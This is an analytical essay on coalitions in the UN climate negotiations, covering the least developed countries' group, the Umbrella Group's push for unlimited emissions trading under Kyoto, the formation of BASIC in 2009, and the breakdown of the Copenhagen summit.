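The UN created the category of least developed countries (LDCs) in 1971, and Article 4.9 of the climate convention requires governments to take account of these countries' needs when providing funding and technology. But the LDCs still had no group of their own in the talks when Youssef Nassef joined the climate secretariat in 1999. Nassef (2026) recalls in *The Evolution of LDCs in the UN Climate Process* that severe floods in Mozambique in 2000 strengthened the case for one.

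Published accounts disagree about when the least developed countries' group was founded. *A study of LDC capacity at the UNFCCC* (Andrei, Tenzing and colleagues, 2016) gives 2001, as does Spotlight Nepal's *Climate Change* (2015), which ties the founding to that year's COP in Marrakesh. But Vanuatu spoke for the group at a preparatory session in Lyon in September 2000, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded it doing so again when the COP opened in The Hague on 13 November. So the countries began to negotiate as a bloc in September 2000. The later date marks when they gained their own institutions and Mali began the regular series of chairs.

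The Hague talks collapsed over the rules for meeting the Kyoto targets, but LDC negotiators had secured a separate section on their countries' needs in one of the draft decisions. Governments adopted that section at Marrakesh in 2001. It created the Least Developed Countries Fund, a group of experts to advise these countries, and a programme to help each one write a national plan for its most urgent adaptation needs.

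These plans started from the problems that communities already had, whereas earlier assessments had started from climate models and worked down to local effects. The reasoning was that a country shouldn't have to wait for perfect forecasts before acting. Mauritania completed the first plan in 2004, according to the UNFCCC. In 2010 governments added longer-term national adaptation plans, which other developing countries and some rich ones have since adopted.

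### Why the LDC Group puts finance first

Poverty adds to a country's climate exposure. CDKN's *Support to the LDC Group Chair and the core team* attributes the group's vulnerability to poverty, fragile economies and a lack of capacity to respond. Many LDCs depend on farming without irrigation, so a drought reduces the harvest and the government's revenue. DDRN's *Power and Participation in Climate Negotiations* adds that these countries can borrow little to recover, so they rely more on outside help.

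LDCs can't afford to pay large emitters to cut emissions, but they can ask richer countries to pay for flood defences or drought-resistant crops, which reduce the harm whether or not emissions fall. Donors also have less to fear from such a request than from a binding target, because they choose how much to pay into the LDC Fund. That probably helped the group win the fund within about a year of its first joint statement, but it also means the fund isn't guaranteed much money.

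The LDCs need outside money even to attend the talks. Andrei and colleagues gathered 32 responses from officials in 24 LDCs, and all of them named the cost of sending delegates as a major obstacle. The secretariat has paid for three delegates per LDC at each COP since 2009, and some governments send nobody else. Many delegates also have to work in English, which is not their first language, and governments that rotate their teams lose experience. The sample leaned towards countries with larger delegations, so the problems may be worse than the responses suggest.

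AOSIS and the LDC Group share most of their demands and differ mainly in which they put first. AOSIS also wants money, but between 2007 and 2009 it spoke most often about mitigation, making 76 statements as a group on that subject, 65 on finance and 51 on adaptation. No comparable count exists for the LDC Group, but its early achievements all concerned adaptation. When it met in Malawi in 2025, it worked on an adaptation goal and called for a fully working fund for climate damage (African Newspage, 2025).

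### Shared members and fossil fuels

The blocs cooperated easily because the same countries helped to build both. Vanuatu provided AOSIS's first chair and was the LDC Group's first spokesman. The Maldives chaired the LDC Group in 2007 and 2008. Vanuatu and the Maldives are no longer LDCs, and seven countries now belong to both blocs.

Some LDCs also export fossil fuels. Angola belonged to OPEC from 2007 until the end of 2023, and South Sudan earns most of its export income from oil. Mozambique began exporting liquefied natural gas in 2022, and Senegal began producing oil in 2024. Timor-Leste, which is in both blocs, has long paid for most of its public spending with oil and gas revenue. Other AOSIS members also produce oil or gas, including Trinidad and Tobago and, since 2019, Guyana.

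Such countries would lose income if their customers burned less fuel, even if they never had to cut their own emissions. The abatement cost in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory doesn't include that loss, which can be very large for a poor country with few other exports. The loss gives these LDCs a reason to resist the strict limits that their exposure would otherwise lead them to support.

There is little direct evidence on how far oil and gas interests have affected the LDC Group's positions. The group still supported the 1.5°C limit at Paris in 2015, when Angola held the chair. Burley (2015), in *A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris*, calls the result a significant success for the group. But a chair speaks for all the members, and the Paris Agreement doesn't mention oil, gas or coal. A proposal to stop producing them would be a much harder test of the group's unity.

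### How much does exposure explain?

Shared exposure to climate change is a good explanation for why AOSIS formed and has held together. Its members come from different regions and income levels, yet they have asked for deep emissions cuts since 1994. Size also affects membership. Bangladesh is low-lying and highly exposed, but it doesn't belong to AOSIS and has more people than all the members combined.

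The LDC Group is harder to explain by climate exposure alone, because membership depends on the UN's list of least developed countries. Xinhua reports that the General Assembly cited economic uncertainty, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities when it postponed Bangladesh's departure from the list. Laos left on schedule in November 2026, but leaving did not reduce its exposure to floods or drought.

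Eight countries left the LDC category between 1994 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *Countries approaching graduation and already graduated*. Five of them were AOSIS members: Cabo Verde, the Maldives, Samoa, Vanuatu, and São Tomé and Príncipe. All five left as they became better off, but they are still in AOSIS.

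## Why did rich countries outside the European Union form the Umbrella Group?

The countries in the Umbrella Group came together after the Kyoto Protocol because they wanted its targets to be cheap to meet. Most of them expected cuts at home to be expensive and hoped to buy reductions abroad, while Russia and Ukraine had emission allowances to sell. Exposure to warming, which unites the members of AOSIS, played little part in the group's formation.

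### From JUSSCANNZ to the Umbrella Group

Before Kyoto, several rich countries outside the EU consulted one another in a loose group called JUSSCANNZ, after Japan, the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Norway and New Zealand. They had reason to consult because the EU countries negotiated together, and only the United States could match their influence. Abreu Mejía (2010) argues in *The Evolution of the Climate Change Regime* that the main struggles after the 1992 convention were between developed countries, and no longer between rich and poor ones.

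The Kyoto Protocol gave these countries a specific interest to defend, which was the ability to meet their targets partly through emissions cuts made abroad. A country that emitted less than its target could sell the unused allowances to one that emitted more. Countries could also earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad, including in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism. But the protocol required trading to be "supplemental" to action at home, and it didn't define the word.

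In June 1998 Canada submitted a joint paper on emissions trading for itself, Australia, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Russia and the United States. UNFCCC's *Preparatory Work Needed for the Fourth Session of the Conference* (1998) reproduces it. The eight governments opposed any limit on how much a country could buy or sell. They argued that a limit would make cuts more expensive and discourage ratification, and that the protocol gave the COP no authority to set one. Ukraine soon joined them, and the coalition became known as the Umbrella Group.

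Switzerland sided with the EU instead. By October 1998 it had endorsed an EU paper on the Clean Development Mechanism that applied the principle that trading should only supplement domestic action. The paper is reproduced in UNFCCC's *Non-Paper on the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)* (1998). In 2000 Switzerland helped form a separate bloc, the Environmental Integrity Group, with Mexico and South Korea.

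The EU wanted a firm ceiling on emissions trading. According to India Environment Portal's *Trading air* (1998), the EU's formula would have required countries to make at least half of their reductions at home. The article, which is hostile to both sides, nicknames the American-led group the "Free Raiders". It also reports that the first official US cost estimates assumed the US would buy as much as 80% of its reductions abroad.

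### What the targets would cost

The countries' individual Kyoto targets varied widely.

| Party | Target, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Union | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
| Canada, Japan | −6% |
| New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine | 0% |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

Governments had considered formulas based on population, national income or the carbon intensity of each economy, but used none of them. West Coast Environmental Law, a Canadian legal group, calls the resulting differences "purely political".

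The US target required a larger cut from forecast emissions than the EU's, even though the EU's target looks the strictest, because US emissions were growing faster. Official forecasters expected US carbon emissions to rise by about a third between 1990 and 2010 without new policies, so a 7% cut from the 1990 level meant emitting about 30% less than forecast. The expected rise in the EU was about 14%, so its target meant emitting about 19% less than forecast.

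Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum organised a comparison of what the targets would cost. Weyant and Hill (1999), in *Introduction and Overview*, describe it as the first comprehensive report of its kind. The IPCC's *International Emissions Quota Trading Regimes*, part of a 2001 assessment by the UN's climate science panel, compiles marginal abatement costs from 13 of the world models. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model, removing the last tonne of carbon needed to meet the target would cost about $190 in the United States, $280 in western Europe and $500 in Japan. If Annex I countries could trade emissions quotas freely, the price would be about $75 in all three.

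The models' estimates differed widely, and in some the American cost was higher than the European one. In most, Japan's was the highest, because Japan already used energy efficiently and had few cheap savings left. Japan also had to cut few tonnes relative to the size of its economy, so the burden on its national income was smaller than one would expect from the $500 figure. Across the rich regions, the panel's 2001 assessment reported that most studies found a loss of between 0.2% and 2% of GDP in 2010 without trading, and between 0.1% and 1.1% with it.

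These estimates explain why Japan and the United States wanted trading, but not why the EU wanted to limit it, since the EU's marginal costs were not clearly lower than the American ones. One reason may be that the EU already had some flexibility under its joint target, which let Portugal and Greece increase their emissions while Germany and Denmark made deep cuts. According to India Environment Portal, the EU also feared that its rivals could buy surplus Russian allowances for less than this internal arrangement would cost.

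### An alliance of buyers and sellers

After the Soviet economy collapsed, Russia and Ukraine were emitting 20–30% less than in 1990, which left them with surplus allowances equal to more than 6% of all Annex I emissions. They could meet their targets without doing anything. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme would therefore class Russia as a low-cost country and Japan as a high-cost one, which would make them unlikely partners.

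Japan and Russia allied because a limit on trading would have hurt them both. At a price of $75, Japan could buy an allowance instead of making a cut that would have cost it $500, and Russia would earn $75 for an allowance it didn't need. A limit would have forced Japan to make more of the expensive cuts and left Russia with allowances it couldn't sell.

The two sides agreed on little else about the market. Buyers wanted a low price and sellers a high one. Egenhofer and Cornillie (2001), in *Reinventing the Climate Negotiations*, point out that they also conflicted over American demands that developing countries take on targets. Such targets would have brought new sellers into a market where Russia might otherwise have supplied up to half of what importing countries needed.

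Similar costs can explain why the buyers worked together, but the whole bloc formed around a rule that was valuable to countries with very different costs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory predicts how strict a treaty each government will want, but it is much less useful for predicting which governments will agree on how to carry the treaty out.

### How the talks broke down at The Hague

Governments met at The Hague in November 2000 to settle the Kyoto rules, and forests became the most visible dispute. Growing trees absorb carbon dioxide, so a country that gets credit for its forests can cut emissions from its power stations and cars by less. The United States, Canada and Japan proposed that each country get full credit for the first 20 million tonnes of carbon its managed forests absorbed each year, and credit for a third of anything above that. A country whose forests absorbed 50 million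 tonnes would have received credit for 30 million.

The EU accepted the idea of forest credits but objected to their scale. The G77 wanted to exclude carbon that forests would have absorbed naturally. The United States and Japan replied that nobody could satisfactorily separate natural growth from the results of management. Norway, though a member of the Umbrella Group, joined the EU and AOSIS in opposing these credits for the first commitment period.

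On 23 November the conference president, the Dutch environment minister Jan Pronk, circulated a compromise. It would have cut credits for forest management by 85% and capped the total from forests and farmland at 3% of a country's base-year emissions. Apart from a special allowance for countries losing carbon through deforestation, forests absorbing 50 million tonnes would have earned at most 7.5 million tonnes of credit. Pronk also proposed that countries meet their targets "primarily through domestic action", but he set no numerical limit on trading.

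Ministers negotiated for about 36 hours and failed to agree. Britain's deputy prime minister, John Prescott, almost brokered a deal between the United States and the EU, but other EU governments rejected it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions speculation that they did so because of forests and the Clean Development Mechanism. It also says that a US-EU deal might not have saved the conference, because the G77 still had disputes with rich countries over money.

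The EU tried again in December with a five-point proposal. The Umbrella Group refused any substantial text on who could trade, who would be liable for invalid allowances, or how far trading could replace emissions cuts at home. Ministers then cancelled a planned meeting in Oslo.

These later talks also exposed divisions within the bloc. Egenhofer and Cornillie describe members vetoing points on which their partners were willing to compromise. The United States and Canada insisted on generous forest credits, while Japan and Australia cared more about avoiding strict enforcement. Once the shared demand for flexibility was no longer an issue, Egenhofer and Cornillie asked, "is there anything left that would unite them?" They were advising the EU to win over Russia and other members, so they had some reason to stress the divisions, but Norway's position on forests supports their point.

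### What the American rejection changed

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. He objected that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy.

The bloc had lost its largest buyer, but its remaining members gained bargaining power. The United States had produced about 36% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so without US ratification, the protocol could reach its 55% threshold only if almost all the other Annex I countries ratified it. Russia, with about 17%, could block the protocol by itself, and Japan could do so together with either Canada or Australia.

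At Bonn and Marrakesh later that year, governments agreed to rules that set no numerical limit on trading. Japan received forest credits of up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, nearly 4% of its 1990 emissions and more than Pronk's ceiling would have allowed. IPPR, a British think tank, calculated that if the United States stayed out and the others made full use of Kyoto's flexibility, Annex I emissions in 2012 could be as much as 9% above their 1990 level instead of 5% below it.

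Among the group's members, Japan, Canada, Norway, Iceland and New Zealand ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but Australia did not until 2007. Russia's ratification in 2004 allowed the treaty to enter into force. The bloc survived, but the Climate Policy Info Hub describes it as a loose coalition whose members' positions diverged over time.

### Why the United States stayed out

High costs seem to explain the American decision, but not why the United States helped to design the protocol and signed it in 1998. Putnam's theory of two-level games implies that negotiators will consider only agreements that their legislatures would ratify. The Senate had clearly warned the US negotiators five months before Kyoto, when it voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or that set targets for rich countries without new commitments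 for developing ones. Ratification needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if every senator votes, so most of the 95 would have had to change their minds.

For *Why the United States did not become a party* (2010), Hovi, Sprinz and Bang asked 26 participants and observers (nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans) what had happened. The interviewees first gave their own explanations, then commented on three that the researchers read aloud.

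Few believed that European governments had preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Some Germans partly agreed, because their delegation had feared criticism at home if it returned with a weak treaty. Others pointed out that the EU had made large concessions to the United States, including emissions trading, and that many delegates doubted the treaty could survive without American participation.

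More of them thought that other delegations had underestimated the Senate. One German recalled a general belief that a determined president could override it, and another said delegations had treated Byrd–Hagel as "just another resolution". An American replied that anyone who doubted a unanimous vote didn't understand the US system.

The explanation with the most support, and the most controversial, was that President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had given up on ratification before Kyoto and wanted a treaty that made them look climate-friendly. US negotiators held out for a target equal to 1990 emissions until Gore arrived and told them to be more flexible. Critics called this explanation cynical, saying that both men cared about the climate and that the administration kept looking for terms the Senate might accept. The administration signed the protocol within 24 hours of Argentina's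 announcement that it would adopt a voluntary target, which suggests that the administration still hoped to meet the Senate's demand for commitments from developing countries.

The interviews took place about ten years after Kyoto. Some interviewees were defending their own work, and none came from a developing country. The interviews are better evidence of what insiders believed than of what Clinton and Gore intended.

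Hovi and colleagues also report that senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farming states were generally the most hostile to carbon pricing. Because just over a third of senators can block a treaty, heavy losses in a minority of states can keep the United States out even when the cost to the whole country is modest.

### Who belongs to the bloc now?

The UNFCCC's list of Umbrella Group members includes Ukraine but no longer includes Russia. The United Kingdom, the newest member, joined in 2023 after leaving the EU.

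The United States is still a party to the climate convention. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A month later it gave notice that it would leave the convention too. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official notification, United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

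## Why did Brazil, South Africa, India and China form BASIC in 2009?

Brazil, South Africa, India and China formed BASIC to resist pressure for binding limits on their own emissions. The US Senate had called for commitments from developing countries since 1997, and by 2009 China emitted more than the United States. Kyoto's first targets ran only until 2012, and governments hoped to use the Copenhagen summit in December 2009 to agree on what would follow.

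### The Beijing meeting

Ministers from the four countries met in Beijing on 27 and 28 November, at China's invitation, nine days before the Copenhagen climate summit opened. Denmark, the summit's host, had just drafted a political agreement, and the ministers responded with their own draft. The acronym BASIC was already the name of a research project that studied climate policy in the same four countries and published its final report in 2007.

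Dialogue Earth's *The BASIC ‘Copenhagen Accord’ revealed* describes the draft, and *China, India, Brazil, South Africa to Set Terms for Copenhagen Talks* (2009) relays what India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, told reporters about it. Their accounts give five main points:

- Developing countries would accept no legally binding emissions cuts.
- Other governments could not monitor actions that developing countries paid for themselves.
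- The Kyoto Protocol would continue, with new cuts for rich countries from 2013 to 2020. The United States, which had never ratified the protocol, would have to make cuts too.
- No country could use border taxes to penalise imports whose production had emitted a lot of carbon.
- A new global fund would pay for emissions cuts, adaptation and technology.

Ramesh said the four countries would walk out of Copenhagen together if others did not meet their terms. They walked out briefly on 14 December, when they thought the talks were neglecting Kyoto's second commitment period, according to Rediff's *India, others stage brief walk out* (2009).

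The four countries wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol because it bound only Annex I countries. A single new treaty would have reopened the question of who had to cut emissions. Sitaram Yechury, a Communist member of India's upper house, complained that the Danish draft no longer distinguished between developed and developing countries.

The refusal of outside checks had an exception, and Ramesh explained India's version in a debate recorded in Rajya Sabha's *Conflicting statements on climate change* (2009). Foreign governments could verify any project they had helped to pay for, but India would only report on the rest, about once every two years. He expected India to pay for most of its own actions, so foreign governments could not verify most of them.

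### What the four had in common

All four countries expected their emissions to keep rising. *Evaluation of the Copenhagen Accord* (den Elzen, Hof and colleagues, 2010) projected that, without new climate policies, China's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020 would be about 3.5 times their 1990 level, India's 2.4 times, Brazil's 1.8 times and South Africa's 1.3 times. The EU's would fall by about 8% over the same period. These figures exclude forests and other land use.

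A cap at a past level of emissions would therefore have been much harder for China or India than for Europe. The rich countries had also industrialised without one. Yechury told the upper house that 550 million Indians had no electricity, and feared that faster cuts would hurt the poor. India's government argued that every person had an equal claim to the atmosphere, and promised only that its emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries.

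The four governments did offer to slow the growth of their emissions. All of them announced targets for 2020 before the summit and sent them to the UN climate secretariat in January 2010. They regarded these pledges as voluntary.

China and India pledged to cut emissions *intensity*, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. Total emissions can still rise under such a pledge if the economy grows enough. If China's economy grew by 8% a year from 2005 to 2020, as den Elzen and colleagues assumed, it would become about 3.2 times as large. Emissions would then rise by about 90% with a 40% cut in intensity, and by about 75% with a 45% cut.

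An intensity target also protects a country that underestimates its own growth. If the economy grows faster than expected, an absolute cap becomes more expensive to meet, while an intensity target allows more emissions. *Comparing Climate Commitments* (McKibbin, Morris and Wilcoxen, 2011) relates the Chinese and Indian pledges to this long-standing worry among developing countries. The risk was greatest for China and India, which expected the fastest growth.

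### How different they were

The four were less alike in other ways. The emissions and income figures below are rounded, and income is GDP per person at market exchange rates.

| Country | Fossil CO2, 2009 (billion tonnes) | Fossil CO2 per person (tonnes) | Income per person | Main source of emissions | Pledge for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.4 | 2 | $8,600 | Deforestation and farming | 36–39% below projected emissions |
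| South Africa | 0.5 | 9–10 | $6,000 | Coal, mostly for electricity | 34% below projected emissions |
| India | 1.6 | 1.3 | $1,100 | Coal, mostly for electricity | 20–25% lower intensity than in 2005 |
| China | 8 | 6 | $3,800 | Coal, for industry and electricity | 40–45% lower intensity than in 2005 |

China emitted about three times as much fossil carbon dioxide as the other three members combined. South Africa emitted about seven times as much per person as India. These figures understate Brazil's total because they leave out emissions from deforestation. Den Elzen and colleagues expected about three quarters of the cuts from Brazil's pledge to come from reducing deforestation. Brazil could achieve much of its target by protecting the Amazon, an option the coal-burning members didn't have.

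India's argument for equal shares per person suited its partners less well. South Africans already emitted more per person than people in the EU. McKibbin and colleagues projected that, without new policies, China's emissions would reach 13 tonnes per person by 2020, compared with 14 in western Europe and 2 in India. An equal-shares rule would have let India's emissions grow for decades but would soon have required China to cut its own.

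The conditions on the pledges differed too. South Africa's pledge, which rose to 42% in 2025, depended on money, technology and other support from abroad (Føyn, Karlsson and colleagues, 2011, *GHG mitigation targets and potentials in large emerging economies*). Brazil's and South Africa's pledges were also hard to check, because a country that overestimates its future emissions can meet its target without doing much.

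### What the pledges would cost

Estimates of the cost differ enormously, especially for China. Den Elzen and colleagues calculated the direct cost of cutting emissions in 2020 and assumed that rich countries would pay half of Brazil's and South Africa's costs. McKibbin and colleagues estimated the effect on each country's GDP, including changes in trade and investment caused by other countries' climate policies.

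| Country | Direct cost, den Elzen and colleagues (share of GDP) | Change in GDP, McKibbin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.27–0.39%, after aid | −0.4%, with no Brazilian target modelled |
| South Africa | 0.12%, after aid | No separate estimate |
| India | Between zero and a gain of 0.04% | +0.7% |
| China | 0.01–0.03% | −3.7% |

In the first study, India could gain by selling emissions credits to rich countries. The two estimates for China differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the researchers disagreed about how much emissions would have risen without the pledge. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that the pledge would cut China's emissions to about 4% below their projected level. McKibbin and colleagues estimated a 22% reduction, and assumed that China would make all of it at home without selling credits.

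The four countries' estimated costs are not close in either set of estimates. In the first, Brazil would pay a larger share of its income than the average rich country, even after receiving aid, while China and India would pay almost nothing. In the second, China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States, which would lose 2.7%.

However, these estimates are a poor test of whether shared costs held BASIC together, because each government chose its own pledge. India's pledge would cost little because it required little beyond what India expected to happen anyway. The opposition in parliament still treated it as a burden. Its leader, Arun Jaitley, said India's emissions intensity had been falling by about 1% a year without special effort, and asked who would pay to speed this up to about 1.5%.

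The cost of limits that others might impose mattered more for forming a bloc. Føyn and colleagues modelled a global limit on warming, somewhat looser than 2°C, in which countries made cuts wherever they were cheapest. The cost of running the energy system to 2100 rose by about 10% in China and 8% in India, but by only 3% in the rest of the world. These figures count costs where the cuts happen. Rich countries could have paid for the cuts, and the four governments wanted a fund for that purpose. The model did not treat Brazil and South Africa as separate regions, so its results are evidence of a shared cost concern only for China and India.

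### Why BASIC stayed in the G77

The four countries never left the G77, although many of its poorer members wanted them to cut emissions. A Bangladeshi negotiator told The Hindu at Copenhagen that "fast-developing nations must also cut their emissions". BASIC replied that its members still had many people living in poverty. The newspaper noted that groups within the G77 now tended to speak separately, although they had spoken with one voice at earlier conferences.

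The AOSIS draft treaty shows how far apart they were. It proposed cutting global emissions by 85% from 1990 levels by 2050. Based on den Elzen and colleagues' figure for 1990, that would have left about 5.5 billion tonnes a year for the whole world, less than China alone was emitting in 2009.

The Beijing draft also offered the poorest countries less than they wanted. Malini Mehra of the Centre for Social Markets, an advocacy group, told Dialogue Earth that it was "very weak" on finance, particularly for the least developed countries.

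*Jairam Naresh addressing Indian Media and CSOs* (Dutta, 2009) reports that India's Jairam Ramesh tried to reassure critics from island and African states by saying there was "no question of breaking away" from the G77. BASIC and the African countries also prepared a joint draft. Zee News reported that they planned to publish it only if another group produced a surprise text like Denmark's.

The bloc kept to this approach after the summit. It invited Yemen, which chaired the G77, to its second ministerial meeting in New Delhi in January 2010 (The Hindu, *Joint Statement issued at the conclusion of the Second Meeting of Ministers*, 2010), but Yemen did not attend. South Africa's environment minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, told reporters that BASIC would not make decisions for the G77, according to Deccan Herald. Ramesh said the test of rich countries' seriousness was whether $10 billion reached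 the least developed countries, small islands and Africa that year, a demand that helped the G77's poorest members and cost BASIC nothing.

G77 membership was useful to the BASIC countries because the group defended the division between rich and developing countries. The G77 could also present that division as a matter of fairness to the poor, which China would have found harder to do alone. The G77's poorer members also had reason to keep the four countries in the group, since rich countries could not easily ignore China and India.

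Kasa, Gullberg and Heggelund anticipated some of this in *The Group of 77 in the international climate negotiations* (2007). They argued that incomes and exposure to warming could not explain why such different countries stayed together in the G77. They thought the members shared a wish to protect their sovereignty and their claim to development assistance, because most were politically weak. China, India and Brazil were becoming politically stronger, but Kasa and colleagues expected them to keep their G77 membership and positions while making separate energy deals with rich countries. These deals provided technology without binding targets, which made the three countries less interested in accepting such targets. Kasa and colleagues thought this was bad for AOSIS and the LDCs.

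### Shared costs or shared status?

One explanation for BASIC is that all four governments expected binding limits to be expensive. McKibbin and colleagues' account of the intensity targets supports this. So does the UNFCCC secretariat's statement that BASIC emphasises the need to protect the "development space" of emerging economies, meaning their room to grow. High costs would make the four countries intermediates or draggers in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme.

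Other researchers emphasise status and bargaining power. *Together Alone* (Hallding, Olsson and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, says the cooperation reflected the four countries' ambition for more influence in global politics. An earlier policy brief, also titled *Together Alone* (Olsson, Atteridge and colleagues, 2010), argues that the four had enough economic and political weight to "play hardball with industrialised countries". Both works also address costs. Elektor's summary of the 2011 report, published under the same title, stresses that each country's domestic priorities limit how far it can work with the others.

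*Mapping the narrative positions of new political groups under the UNFCCC* (Blaxekjær and Nielsen, 2014) examines how groups describe themselves and the climate problem, and treats these descriptions as part of a group's identity. It finds that BASIC defended a strict division of responsibility between rich and developing countries, while several other new groups wanted both to share responsibility. But the division also spared BASIC's members binding targets, so their defence of it doesn't show whether they were motivated by identity or by the cost of meeting such targets.

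In *There Has Been A Shift*, Ramesh (2009) told parliament after the summit that the demand for outside checks was aimed at China, whose figures other governments did not fully trust. No government had questioned India's data, he said, and India already published the carbon dioxide emissions of every power station. As proof that India had little to fear from scrutiny, he recalled that a US report in about 1990 had put methane from India's rice fields at 38 million tonnes a year. Indian scientists measured about 4 million, and that figure became accepted internationally.

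Yet India joined China in resisting the words "review", "scrutiny" and "verification" for almost 36 hours, up to BASIC's final meeting with the United States. Allowing the checks would have cost India very little money. Concern about sovereignty explains the resistance better than cost does, especially since members of India's parliament had objected to any foreign scrutiny. India may also have been bargaining, supporting China on checks in return for China's support on other points.

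Abatement costs also do not easily explain membership in BASIC. Indonesia was not a member, although it belonged to the G77 and had a much larger economy than South Africa. Most of its emissions came from forests and peatlands, and Den Elzen and colleagues put the cost of its pledge at 0.28% of GDP, almost the same as their lower estimate for Brazil. South Africa had political standing in Africa and had already worked with India and Brazil for six years in a forum called IBSA. Its standing and these ties probably explain its membership better than its abatement costs or the size of its economy.

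Costs better explain the refusal to accept binding caps, at least for China and India. They also help explain the timing of the bloc's formation. The four countries had differed from most of the G77 for years, but joined together only when a new agreement threatened to remove the protection that Kyoto gave them.

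## Why did the blocs deadlock at Copenhagen in 2009?

In two weeks of talks at Copenhagen in December 2009, the blocs could not agree on binding emission targets, so on the last day about 25 leaders wrote a weaker, voluntary deal. That night a handful of countries refused to let the conference adopt even that. Costs explain much of the failure to agree on binding targets, but little of the failure to adopt the voluntary deal.

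The table shows what each bloc asked for. Most entries come from statements in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). BASIC's row is based on its draft agreement and its ministers' arguments. A dash means the bloc's main statements did not mention the subject.

| Bloc | Temperature goal | Binding targets | Outside checks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS | Below 1.5°C | A binding outcome with cuts by all major emitters, and new Kyoto targets | — | Stable and adequate funding, no figure |
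| LDC Group | — | New Kyoto targets for rich countries, negotiated separately from the rest | — | $2 billion for the LDC Fund, and finance on top of ordinary aid |
| Umbrella Group | 2°C, with global emissions halved by 2050 | One new treaty that binds all major economies | "Robust" checks on its own members; Canada wanted international review of all countries' actions | $10 billion a year by 2012 |
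| BASIC | 2°C, without a target for global emissions | A 40% cut by rich countries by 2020, nothing binding for developing ones | Only on projects that foreign money supports | More money from rich countries, through a new fund |
| EU | Below 2°C | A binding agreement that covers all countries, at Copenhagen or in 2010 | — | About €100 billion a year by 2020 |

Nobody expected AOSIS or the LDC Group to make large cuts, which probably explains why they had little to say about outside checks.

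### Two sets of talks

Governments had agreed in Bali in 2007 to negotiate in two groups. One worked under the Kyoto Protocol on new targets for Annex I countries after 2012. Those targets could not bind the United States, which had never ratified the protocol. The other group worked under the climate convention, which the United States had joined, and dealt with everything else, including money, forests and developing countries' emissions.

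Most developing countries, like BASIC, wanted to keep the two negotiating groups apart so that only rich countries would have binding targets. Japan and Australia worried that any target they accepted in the Kyoto group would bind them but not China or the United States, the two largest emitters. *Copenhagen According to USA*, a reconstruction of the summit by the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports that Japan and Australia blocked targets in the Kyoto group while the United States blocked them in the other. The magazine is hostile to the rich countries, but Japan openly called for action by all major emitters, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2009* (2009).

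By the time the summit opened, the convention group's draft was nearly 200 pages long. It contained thousands of square brackets, which mark wording that governments dispute.

### The leaked Danish draft

Denmark, the host, doubted that such a text could become a treaty. Its prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, had suggested a "politically binding" agreement a few weeks earlier. This broke a promise Denmark had made to Brazil and other developing countries when it lobbied to host the summit, according to *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), a Harvard teaching case that draws on interviews with delegates. About a week before the summit opened, the Danes met privately with 20 to 30 governments to work on a compromise text.

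The Guardian published a version of Denmark's draft agreement on 8 December, the second day of the conference. It contained the 2°C limit, $10 billion a year for poor countries and few other numbers. Lumumba Di-Aping of Sudan, who spoke for the G77, objected that it was an attempt "to treat rich and poor countries as equal". Yvo de Boer, the UN's top climate official, correctly called it an informal paper with no standing in the talks, but this did not reassure the critics. BASIC and AOSIS circulated their own drafts. Many developing countries now suspected that anything Denmark proposed had come from the rich countries.

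### Tuvalu's protocol and the split in the G77

On 9 December Tuvalu asked the conference to set up a formal group to discuss new protocols to the convention. Tuvalu had proposed a protocol, as had Australia, Costa Rica, Japan and the United States. It wanted stricter targets for rich countries, a 1.5°C limit and a binding treaty that would operate alongside the Kyoto Protocol rather than replace it.

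The request divided the developing countries in public. AOSIS, Senegal and Kenya supported it. China and India opposed it, along with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Algeria, Nigeria, Venezuela and Ecuador. China argued that governments should carry out their existing commitments first. Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister presiding over the summit, said she could not form the group without consensus. Tuvalu then proposed suspending the conference until governments settled the matter, and took a similar position in the Kyoto talks the next day.

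This split follows costs closely. Seven of the nine opponents exported oil, and the other two had the fastest-growing emissions of any large economies. Brazil and South Africa do not appear among the opponents, and South Africa later said it wanted binding outcomes from both sets of talks. AOSIS was not fully united either, since Papua New Guinea announced it did not support the bloc's proposal.

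Tuvalu's chief negotiator, Ian Fry, also blamed Washington, complaining on 12 December that the whole world was "waiting for some senators in the US Congress". The conference never discussed the substance of the protocols, and the item moved automatically to the next year's agenda.

### Lost days

On Monday 14 December the African countries and the LDC Group, backed by the rest of the G77, halted most of the talks for about five hours. The protesters said ministers had spent 80% of their weekend meetings on long-term goals and developing countries' actions, and only 20% on new targets for rich countries. Hedegaard promised to give the two subjects equal time.

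Two days later Rasmussen took over as president, and the Danes announced that they would introduce two new texts "based substantially" on those of the negotiating groups. Delegates who had stayed up all night working on the groups' texts were furious. A plenary meeting due at 1 p.m. began at about 10 p.m., when its chair explained that Rasmussen was "consulting on how to conduct consultations". On Thursday Rasmussen gave up and agreed to work from the groups' texts alone. That satisfied the critics, but it left presidents and prime ministers, many of whom had already arrived, with a draft they could not negotiate.

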